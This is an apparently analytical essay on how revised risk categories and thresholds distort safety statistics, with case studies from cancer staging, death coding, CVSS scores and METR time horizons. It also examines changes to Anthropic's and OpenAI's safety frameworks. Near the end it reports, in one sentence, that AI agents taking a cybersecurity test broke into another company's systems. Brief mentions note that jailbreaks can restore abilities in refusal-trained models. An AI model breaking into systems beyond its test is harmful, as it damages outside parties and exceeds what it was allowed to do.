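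The chatbot comes fourth, although it has by far the most users, because its verdict is unlikely to change and its developer could update it the same day. A newly discovered jailbreak could raise its C from 1 to 3 and its priority to 18, the same as the job-ranking tool's. The order therefore needs updating when there is important new evidence, even if the rules stay the same.

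## Comparing safety figures from before and after a revision

When a revision moves systems between categories, a category's average risk score or incident rate covers a different group of systems than before. These figures can rise or fall even if every system is as dangerous as it was.

### How both averages can fall at once

Suppose a regulator scores six models for risk and classes anything above 5 as higher-risk. The models score 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9, so two are higher-risk. The regulator then lowers the threshold to 3.5, which moves the model that scored 4 into the higher-risk class.

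| Group | Scores before | Average before | Scores after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Higher-risk | 8, 9 | 8.5 | 4, 8, 9 | 7 |
| All models | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9 | 4.5 |

The regulator could truthfully announce that average risk had fallen by 20% in one group and 18% in the other, even though no model had changed. Both averages fell because the model that moved was the most dangerous in its old group and is the least dangerous in its new one. This effect is called stage migration, after the stages doctors use to describe how far a cancer has spread.

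Moving a model from one risk group to another lowers the average score of both groups if the model scores above the average of the group it leaves and below the average of the group it joins. This always happens when a regulator sorts models by the same score it averages and lowers the threshold. Raising the threshold increases both averages, so both groups look more dangerous. If the regulator sorts models by one measure, such as training compute, and averages another, such as incidents, the averages can move in either direction.

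The average for all six models stays at 4.5, so publishing an overall figure is an easy safeguard. However, that figure can hide a real change in a small group. If the most dangerous model's score rose from 9 to 10, the overall average would rise only to about 4.7.

### Stage migration in cancer

Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) described the effect in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*. The title refers to a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. The researchers compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the 1977 group, overall and in each of the three main stages.

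Many of the 1977 patients had new kinds of scan, which revealed secondary tumours that would previously have gone unnoticed. Doctors therefore put some patients in a later stage than they would have before. These patients had a worse outlook than others in the earlier stage but a better one than others in the later stage, so survival rates rose in both stages without anyone living longer. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which don't depend on scans, survival was similar in 1977 and in the earlier period.

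Stage migration can't explain why overall survival also rose, because moving patients between stages doesn't change the survival of the whole group. Feinstein and colleagues also found a "zero-time shift": the 1977 patients were at a more favourable point in their illness when researchers started counting their survival time. AI statistics could be skewed in the same way. If a regulator measured the time to a model's first serious incident from the provider's notification instead of from the model's release, models would seem to run longer without an incident.

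In the lung cancer study, the evidence about patients changed, but new definitions can have the same effect. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* compares two editions of a staging manual. The newer edition put 11.9% of patients in a different stage, which artificially changed the survival rates for early-stage disease but not for advanced disease. It also predicted patients' outcomes better, so even a revision that improves a scheme can make it misleading to compare figures from before and after.

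### Classifying the same cases twice

The most direct remedy is to classify the same cases under both versions and count how many change category. American statisticians did this when the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for deaths from 1999 onward. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9, and it uses different rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions.

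Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, reported the first results. They took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. They then calculated a comparability ratio for each cause:

C = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

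| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, and counts the other condition instead |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | ICD-10 ignores cardiac arrest if the certificate gives a more specific cause |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | It now takes precedence over pneumonia, and includes septic shock |
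| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" now count |

The raw figures show 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, a fall of 30.7%. To make the 1998 figure comparable, the statisticians multiplied it by the ratio (91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144). On that basis, deaths fell by only 0.7%. Without double coding, the fall in the raw figures could have been mistaken for about 28,000 lives saved.

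Double coding was a lot of work, even with software. The programs rejected about a fifth of the 1996 records, leaving more than 450,000 to code by hand. Only 13,703 of these were ready in time for the first report. The whole switch to ICD-10 took a team of epidemiologists, statisticians, programmers and other specialists seven years.

### What a conversion ratio leaves out

A comparability ratio measures only the net change, so it can correct a national total but gives little information about which deaths moved. The ratio for cancer is 1.0068, close to 1, even though a substantial number of deaths entered the category and others left it. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* used nearly 2.3 million double-coded deaths to measure how well the two versions agreed on individual cases. Sensitivity, the share of a category's deaths that the classification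 correctly picks out, ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 depending on the cause.

Ratios also go out of date. The Alzheimer's ratio is based on 1996 deaths, but doctors recorded Alzheimer's-type dementia more often in the following years. Anderson and colleagues estimated the ratio was at least 1.69 for 1998 and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Anyone who adjusted the 1998 figure with the published ratio would have mistaken part of the effect of the new rules for a real rise in the disease. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that the ratios may not apply to figures for a particular age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes differs between groups.

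A ratio for AI models could go out of date even faster. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, 24 of the 77 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 will also be above 10^26, which gives a ratio of 0.31. The same calculation gives 0.16 for the end of 2025 and 0.49 for the end of 2028. If a regulator raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and used the 2026 ratio to convert its count for the end of 2025, the result would be about twice as high as it would be with the 2025 ratio.

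### Software flaws under two scoring systems

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3, released in 2015, changed both the questions and the arithmetic. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. For a flaw that does some damage, and does it only within the part of the system responsible for the flaw, they are:

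- version 2: (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5) × 1.176
- version 3: impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

Impact is how much damage an attack could do, and exploitability is how easy the attack is. Version 3 also calculates both differently, for example by including whether the attacker needs a user's help, such as a click on a link.

Cisco compared the two versions using 3,862 flaws disclosed between January and early October 2016. The average score rose from 6.5 to 7.4. Of the flaws rated Medium under version 2, 44% became High, and 28% of those rated High became Critical. Altogether, 1,077 flaws moved from Low or Medium to High or Critical, so a company that had promised to repair every High or Critical flaw within a month would have had 52% more to repair.

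Part of this change comes only from new labels. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), version 2 has no Critical rating, and scores from 7.0 to 10.0 are High. In version 3, scores of 9.0 and above are Critical. A flaw could therefore score 9.5 under both versions and still move from High to Critical. But the boundary between Medium and High is 7.0 in both versions, so a flaw can cross it only if its score changes.

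The average score rose by a factor of about 1.14, but multiplying a flaw's old score by 1.14 wouldn't reliably give its new one. People also score inconsistently even when the rules stay the same. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which ratings differed between evaluators, and even for the same evaluator over time. Anyone who classifies cases under two schemes should also classify some of them twice under the old one, to see how much of the difference is ordinary disagreement.

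One way to deal with the break in the scores is to use only the older version. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) used only CVSS version 2 for its 312 flaws in cryptographic software, because NVD did not go back and score flaws published before 20 December 2015 under version 3. This kept the figures consistent but gave up the improvements in version 3. Researchers can't do the same for recent flaws, because NVD stopped producing version 2 scores on 13 July 2022, as its *Retirement of CVSS v2* announced, though it kept the old scores in the database.

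In *Cleaning the NVD*, Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020) tried to fill the gap instead. Only about 37,500 of the 107,200 flaws in the database in May 2018 had version 3 ratings, so they trained a machine-learning model to predict the rest. This produces a complete series, but the older part consists of predictions, and readers need to know which values those are.

In *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape*, Gueye and Mell (2021) kept two separate series, one using version 2 data from 2005 to 2019 and the other using version 3 data from 2015 to 2019. The mix of flaws hardly changed in either series, so they could draw a conclusion about the whole period without converting any scores. They warn that "complete", the top impact rating in version 2, doesn't mean the same as "high" in version 3, although it would be natural to match them.

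### Keeping the raw measurements

If an organisation keeps the measurement behind each label, it can apply a new threshold to old cases. A recorded figure of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP shows that a model is below a new threshold of 10^26, subject to errors in the compute estimate, while the label "above 10^25 FLOP" doesn't. The European Commission already gets a compute figure with each notification, so it could apply almost any new compute threshold to those models.

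Raw measurements can also correct for stage migration. *Impact of tumour size on axillary involvement and distant dissemination* compares the risk that breast cancer had spread within five years in patients from two periods, 1954–1983 and 1984–1990. When the researchers adjusted only for whether a tumour was above or below 3 cm, the relative risk was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.41). When they adjusted for its actual size, the relative risk fell to 1.09 (0.99 to 1.20). Most of the apparent difference between the periods came from dividing tumours into two broad groups.

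Storing raw data costs little, but developers may consider the data trade secrets, and detailed results from dangerous-capability tests could help someone misuse a model. A regulator can keep the data confidential and publish only the recalculated totals, though outsiders then have to trust its calculations. Raw data help only if someone measured what the new scheme uses at the time. For example, records of training compute can't show whether a model could have helped with a cyberattack.

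### Counts and incident rates for AI models

If the EU raised its compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, a chart that didn't mark the change would show the forecast number of systemic-risk models falling by more than two thirds, although every model would still exist.

Incident rates are harder to interpret because the number of incidents and the number of models both change. Suppose an independent monitor recorded these invented figures for one year:

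| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Incidents | Incidents per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^25 | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Above 10^26 | 25 | 50 | 2.00 |

With the threshold at 10^25, there is 1 incident per model inside the category (75 / 75) and 0.1 outside it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 changes these rates to 2 (50 / 25) and 0.18 (45 / 250). Both groups seem to have become much more dangerous, but the overall rate is 0.35 with either threshold.

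The regulator's own data would be even more confusing. Providers would no longer have to report serious incidents involving models that left the category. If nobody else told the regulator about the 25 incidents in the middle group, its total would fall from 75 to 50. The threshold change alone could then lead the regulator to report a third fewer incidents overall but twice as many per model.

Publishing both versions for a year or two would prevent this misunderstanding. The regulator would have to keep collecting notifications and incident reports for models that had left the category, so providers would lose some of the relief that the higher threshold was meant to give them. A short annual form for those models might be a fair compromise. At the very least, the regulator should recalculate the last few years' figures under the new threshold before it stops collecting the data.

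### How METR's time horizons changed

METR has revised one of the best-known measures of AI progress and re-estimated some of its old values. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a human. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate changes with task length. σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. METR estimates h and β from many attempts at many tasks, so changing the tasks can change a model's horizon.

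METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, including these six:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
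| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. GPT-5's, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes. But the revision steepened the trend, because the older models' values fell and the newer models' values rose. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 34-fold on the old estimates and 89-fold on the new ones. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

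The revision could also have changed whether a model needed extra safeguards. If a framework had required them for models with a time horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold before the revision, at 138 minutes, and above it afterward, at 214. Since the model and the threshold would have stayed the same, this would have been a change in evidence rather than a reclassification.

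To find out how much the new software mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the old software and 270 on the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. Three models that METR tested on the new tasks had very similar results with both versions of the software. METR concluded that most of the change came from the new tasks and random variation, and relatively little from the software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

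No single ratio can convert the old estimates, because the new values range from 0.42 to 1.55 times the old ones. METR's old estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 173 minutes, and there is no new one. Multiplying the old estimate by Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of new to old gives 192 minutes, while using GPT-5's ratio gives 268. Anyone comparing this model with a newer one would do better to use old estimates for both, where they exist.

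METR has kept this possible by offering both series in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with the raw data and the analysis code. Raw results also make it easier to correct statistical mistakes. According to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR later fixed a modelling error that had inflated recent models' time horizons, which reduced some of them by up to 20%. A correction like this only requires fitting the formula again to the recorded passes and failures, so it can include models that nobody can run any more.

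### Scores of safety frameworks

External scores of safety frameworks can become outdated within months. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI have all revised their frameworks since, so a ranking that uses these scores compares current frameworks with superseded ones.

A revised framework could score higher or lower than the old version. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions had weakened some commitments and that this affected scores, but a later revision might add commitments that score well. To find out, someone has to score the new text against the same 65 criteria.

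The researchers published a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader can search a new framework for the quoted passages and mark any score whose supporting passage is missing. This is quicker than scoring everything again, but it only shows which old scores are doubtful and misses new commitments that deserve credit.

The scorers may also revise their criteria. If a company's score then rose from 34% to 40%, readers couldn't tell whether the framework had improved or the criteria had become easier to meet. The scorers could check by applying the new criteria to the old framework as well. If it also scored 40%, the whole increase would come from the change in criteria. This kind of double classification needs only a saved copy of the old document and some of the scorers' time.

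### When nobody can classify the old cases again

Double classification needs the old cases, or good enough records of them, and these can go missing. Miniño and Anderson report in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that 21,290 of the 2,318,212 American death records in the final file had no usable ICD-10 code. In some cases, the original computer files had been lost. In others, states had corrected the cause of death in the main database but not in the files used for the new coding. These records were 0.9% of the total, too few to do much harm to the comparison.

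AI records have much larger gaps. METR did not re-estimate 19 of its 33 models, in some cases because the developer no longer offered the model and in others because the model was too far behind the leading ones to affect the trend much. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so access to an old model is not always enough. A test can also become unusable if its answers leak into training data, or if the organisation that ran it deletes the environment.

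METR ran two models, an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before the models were withdrawn, although it had to use the old software. Developers could make this routine by running any planned new tests on a model before they retire it. They could also keep the model's weights and give auditors access later, but this would require storing the weights securely and maintaining software that can still run them.

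If neither the model nor its detailed results are still available, the honest option is to mark a break in the series. On a chart, the publisher can end one line and start another, with a note explaining what changed. This takes little work, but readers lose the long trend they probably wanted, and a publisher may be tempted to join the lines anyway.

Combining figures from before and after a revision can be reasonable if the publisher discloses it. To estimate a trend from 2019, METR combined its new estimates with the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and marked those three points in a different colour. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. But some of that agreement arises because the two trends share their three earliest points, and it doesn't show that the new tasks would have given the same results for the older models.

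## Judging whether a revision corrects a category or loosens it

Comparable figures show how much a revision changed the verdicts, but not whether the new category is better. By Zhu's count, three quarters of developers' material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but some of those changes may have been sensible. The same increase in a threshold can correct a category if the old threshold caught harmless models, or loosen it if the old threshold caught dangerous ones.

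### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a correction from a loosening, though each can mislead.

| Test | Question | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Did new evidence about the hazard prompt the change? | The developer usually holds the evidence and chooses what to publish |
| Timing | Did the change come before any system neared the threshold? | An early change can still be a loosening, and sometimes only a close case reveals a badly drawn threshold |
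| Consistency | Does the new rule treat past systems and equally dangerous new ones alike? | A rule that is equally lax towards everything passes |
| Coverage | Does some other duty still cover the same hazard? | The other duty may be weaker, start later or bind nobody |

The evidence test concerns only the hazard itself. If a trial found that beginners did no better at laboratory work with a model's help than without it, the old threshold was probably too low. A developer might also have a good reason to change its rules if its safeguards were expensive or its competitors did without them, but the model would be as dangerous as before.

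Timing matters mainly when a revision loosens a rule. A developer has an obvious interest in relaxing a threshold that its next model is about to reach, while tightening the rules at that point would go against its short-term interest. Outsiders find timing hard to judge because they rarely know what a company's unreleased models can do.

To apply the consistency test, a reviewer applies the new rule to old systems. If the rule would clear the developer's next model but still restrict last year's weaker one, somebody probably wrote it with the next model in mind. The test helps little when no past system came near the threshold, because almost any rule would then classify those systems the same way.

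OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much the coverage test depends on details. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI said it dropped the category because persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which now cover only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would rely instead on other measures, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

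thezvi was unconvinced, and quoted the old Critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act. An ability like that could plausibly cause damage on the scale OpenAI requires. The remaining measures were also weaker, because a ban on campaigning restricts users while the old threshold could stop a release. Since then, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties, has included risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The result of the coverage test therefore improved about a year after the revision, although OpenAI had not put persuasion back in its main framework.

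Passing one test is not enough, because each detects a different fault. Suppose a developer's new trial suggests that its models help beginners less than it had thought, so it raises its threshold for biological weapons. The change passes the evidence test. But it fails on timing and coverage if the trial used last year's model, a far more capable one is due next month, and only the terms of use still cover the hazard. Another developer could pass the timing test simply by abolishing a threshold years before any model came near it. A revision can also fail the coverage test and still be a correction, because no other duty needs to cover a hazard that good evidence shows doesn't exist.

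### The dispute over Anthropic's pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that wording and turned some of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

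Anthropic mainly argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on every leading developer, so if it stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

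The company also argues that its thresholds were too vague to work as intended. It had hoped to use a model crossing one as evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. But it could not always tell whether a model had crossed one, as with Claude Opus 4, so it had only a weak case for asking everyone else to add safeguards.

The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguard levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's intent.

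Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a detailed blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

Critics replied that the old commitment had been stronger than the company now suggested. Some said they had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let people believe the commitment was binding. The text had always contained an escape clause, but the first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's clause was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic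 would then also argue for regulation to the US government.

Much of the dispute depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Version 3.0 removed only a false assurance if the company would never have done so, but a real constraint if it might have. In that case, the revision perhaps also removed a useful signal, since a leading company that stopped work because of the danger would have attracted far more attention than another report. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, thought a pause had always been unlikely, which is one reason they worried less about the change than other critics did.

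Their first reaction was nevertheless negative, and they became more positive only after studying the details. They compare three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which can cover models used only inside the company.

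Those three options leave out some intermediate ones. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain capability level. Either would have been much less burdensome than a pause, and Anthropic could have kept it whatever its competitors did.

### Testing version 3.0

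Version 3.0 mostly fails the evidence test. Anthropic had learned that thresholds were hard to apply, higher security was hard to achieve and governments were slow to act. These findings are relevant to whether the old policy was realistic, but they don't suggest that the models were less dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

The result on timing is less clear. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, which is true of the levels it had left largely undefined. But it abolished the AI R&D-4 threshold, and the "affirmative case" that went with it, only two weeks after saying that AI R&D-4 was becoming harder to rule out. An outsider can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic revised the policy to avoid the work that threshold required.

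The new policy does well on consistency because Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and lowered no other existing safeguards. However, the revision mainly affected future models, and no past model had required Anthropic to pause, so this result is weak evidence about the most disputed change.

Anthropic's new commitments only partly replace the old ones. It introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. But the roadmap's goals are not binding, and protection against theft by state hackers is now only a recommendation to the industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear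 lead.

On these results, version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's commitments for future models, although the escape clause makes the loosening smaller than it first appears. That doesn't make the revision a mistake, because a promise the company would not have kept gave the public little protection, and admitting this has some value. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models even though it was no longer implicitly committed to doing so. Critics who expected the revision to make pauses less likely may still be right about the next one, because Anthropic can now decide when to stop and resume without breaking a promise.

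### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in one of the areas the framework tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and meet three conditions:

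- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards reduce risk less when an equally capable, unprotected model is already available. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT may only inconvenience legitimate users.

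The weakness is that small risks from several developers can add up. Suppose an unprotected model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Five other developers each add 0.1 percentage points with strong safeguards, for a total of 1.5%. If each relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.3 points, the total rises to 2.5%. Each developer could say that its own decision raised the risk by only 0.2 points, although together they raised it by two thirds.

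OpenAI's third condition requires it to keep its standards above the competitor's. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum, and others could lower their standards to just above it. The public acknowledgement is probably more useful, because governments and other companies would learn about the change and could respond.

OpenAI did not present the clause as a response to new evidence that any model was less dangerous, so its adoption fails the evidence test. Using the clause could pass, because a competitor's release can change how much harm a safeguard prevents, but OpenAI would have to show that this had happened for the particular hazard.

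When OpenAI adopted the clause in April 2025, it said that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Only two months later, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The clause took no safeguards away from older models, so it passes the consistency test for past systems. But if OpenAI used it, two equally capable models could need different safeguards because a competitor released a model between them. As for coverage, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not start until August 2025, so at first little outside the framework would have stopped OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards. The EU's code of practice now requires its signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives the company less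 room to relax them.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. But even without the clause, its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that judgement. If competitors release more dangerous models, the group could accept weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the clause or making a public announcement.

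### Who could approve or stop the changes

Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had approved version 3.0. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, proposed changes to the policy. The board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Under version 3.0, the board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

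OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a similar internal process. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision.

Neither process gives anyone outside the company a formal right to object. Employees can report suspected violations, and a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. These measures test compliance with the policy, not whether a revision was wise. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification but not to get permission for it. By contrast, if the European Commission changed its compute threshold, Parliament or the Council could block the change.

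A developer could let outsiders comment on any proposed loosening without giving them a veto. It might publish the proposal and the evidence 30 days before the change takes effect, and reply to the main objections. Critics could then point out a missing duty or a suspicious date while the text could still change. The developer could exempt changes that tighten a rule, so that urgent protections wouldn't have to wait.

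### Drift without an amendment

A category can also become looser if the people applying it gradually accept more, even when nobody edits its definition. The tests above would miss this drift because they apply only to revisions.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

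Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981. The design was not supposed to allow such damage, but they investigated it, calculated that the seal could survive worse and classified the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, the teams at NASA and the rocket's manufacturer compared it with what they had already accepted. They also came to see hot gas getting past the first seal as tolerable, because a second seal backed it up. After serious damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then repeatedly waived it.

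On the evening before the last launch, the manufacturer's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. Managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the manufacturer's management withdrew the advice. Years of accepting damage meant that engineers now had to show that the seals were unsafe in the cold, rather than that they were safe.

Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". In Vaughan's account, pressure to launch shaped the organisation, but the managers mostly followed its procedures, and each decision looked reasonable beside the one before. This differs from the popular story, in which managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan's study is detailed, but it covers a single case, studied because it ended in disaster, so it can't be used to estimate how often organisations accept deviations and turn out to be right.

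In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. About half the dots came from the blue part of the range in the first 200 trials, but for one group this share later fell to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The shift persisted when the researchers warned people about the change in frequency, and even when they offered money for consistent answers.

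The researchers found a similar pattern with 800 computer-generated faces and with 240 proposals for scientific studies. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see milder ones as threatening, and when unethical proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would have allowed before.

People became stricter in these results, which seems to be the opposite of what happened with Challenger. When the researchers instead made blue dots more common, participants became less willing to call a dot blue, and this result is more relevant if dangerous capabilities spread. An assessor in 2024 might have been alarmed that a model could plan a laboratory procedure. After seeing fifty models do it, the same assessor might consider it normal and reserve "high" for something more impressive.

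Applying either body of work to AI assessors is an inference. Levari and colleagues tested quick judgements, mostly about simple images, whereas an assessment team may spend weeks evaluating one model using written criteria and numerical results. Written criteria should reduce drift, but assessors' interpretations of terms such as "meaningful" help or "substantial" acceleration could still shift considerably.

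An organisation could check whether its assessors' judgement has drifted by hiding old cases among new ones. Suppose assessors rated eight of ten anonymised test reports as above a threshold in 2025. If they rate only five of the same ten above it in 2027, their judgement has probably shifted, because the evidence and the written rule are the same. The reports would need careful editing, since an experienced assessor might recognise a famous model from its scores.

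### What drift costs oversight

Some costs of drift are well documented, but others rest mainly on argument. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies learn to design systems around risk categories. They might split a product into modules or rename it to avoid a threshold, which moves the harm somewhere less visible. This is plausible, but the paper gives no data on how often it happens.

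The table applies to drift through amendments as well as through shifting judgement.

| Cost | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers that never fire | Documented in one case, otherwise argued | Anthropic abolished AI R&D-4 soon after saying it was becoming harder to rule out |
| Lost baselines | Documented | OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium", so readers can't compare models below High |
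| Assessments that must be redone | Documented for death statistics, argued for AI | American statisticians had to recode more than two million death records, but there is no comparable public figure for AI |
| Gaming | Argued | Paz and Gasiola and colleagues reason from companies' incentives |
| Lower trust | Documented as a reaction, but not measured | Williams and Freund report complaints about Anthropic, not a survey |

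Risk thresholds sometimes lead companies to make substantial changes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its model Astra, and it paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. That assessment and a separate incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems, led OpenAI to slow its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

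The framework's strictest rule had less effect. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded both that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so it saw no need for a full halt. OpenAI announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

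This sequence shows how much depends on when a company declares a threshold reached, but it doesn't show that Astra's safeguards were inadequate, because OpenAI had used the intervening weeks to strengthen them. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was already near or above that threshold, the company said it would "evolve" the framework. There is no public sign that it published a new version before the release.

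### What it costs to keep a bad category

Refusing to revise a category can also cause problems. OpenAI's first framework tested safeguards by running the capability tests again on the protected model. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions would do badly on such a test, even if a jailbreak could restore its full ability. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in its 2025 change log and replaced it with separate checks of each safeguard. Keeping the old method would have made figures easier to compare across years, but some models would have continued to look safer than they were.

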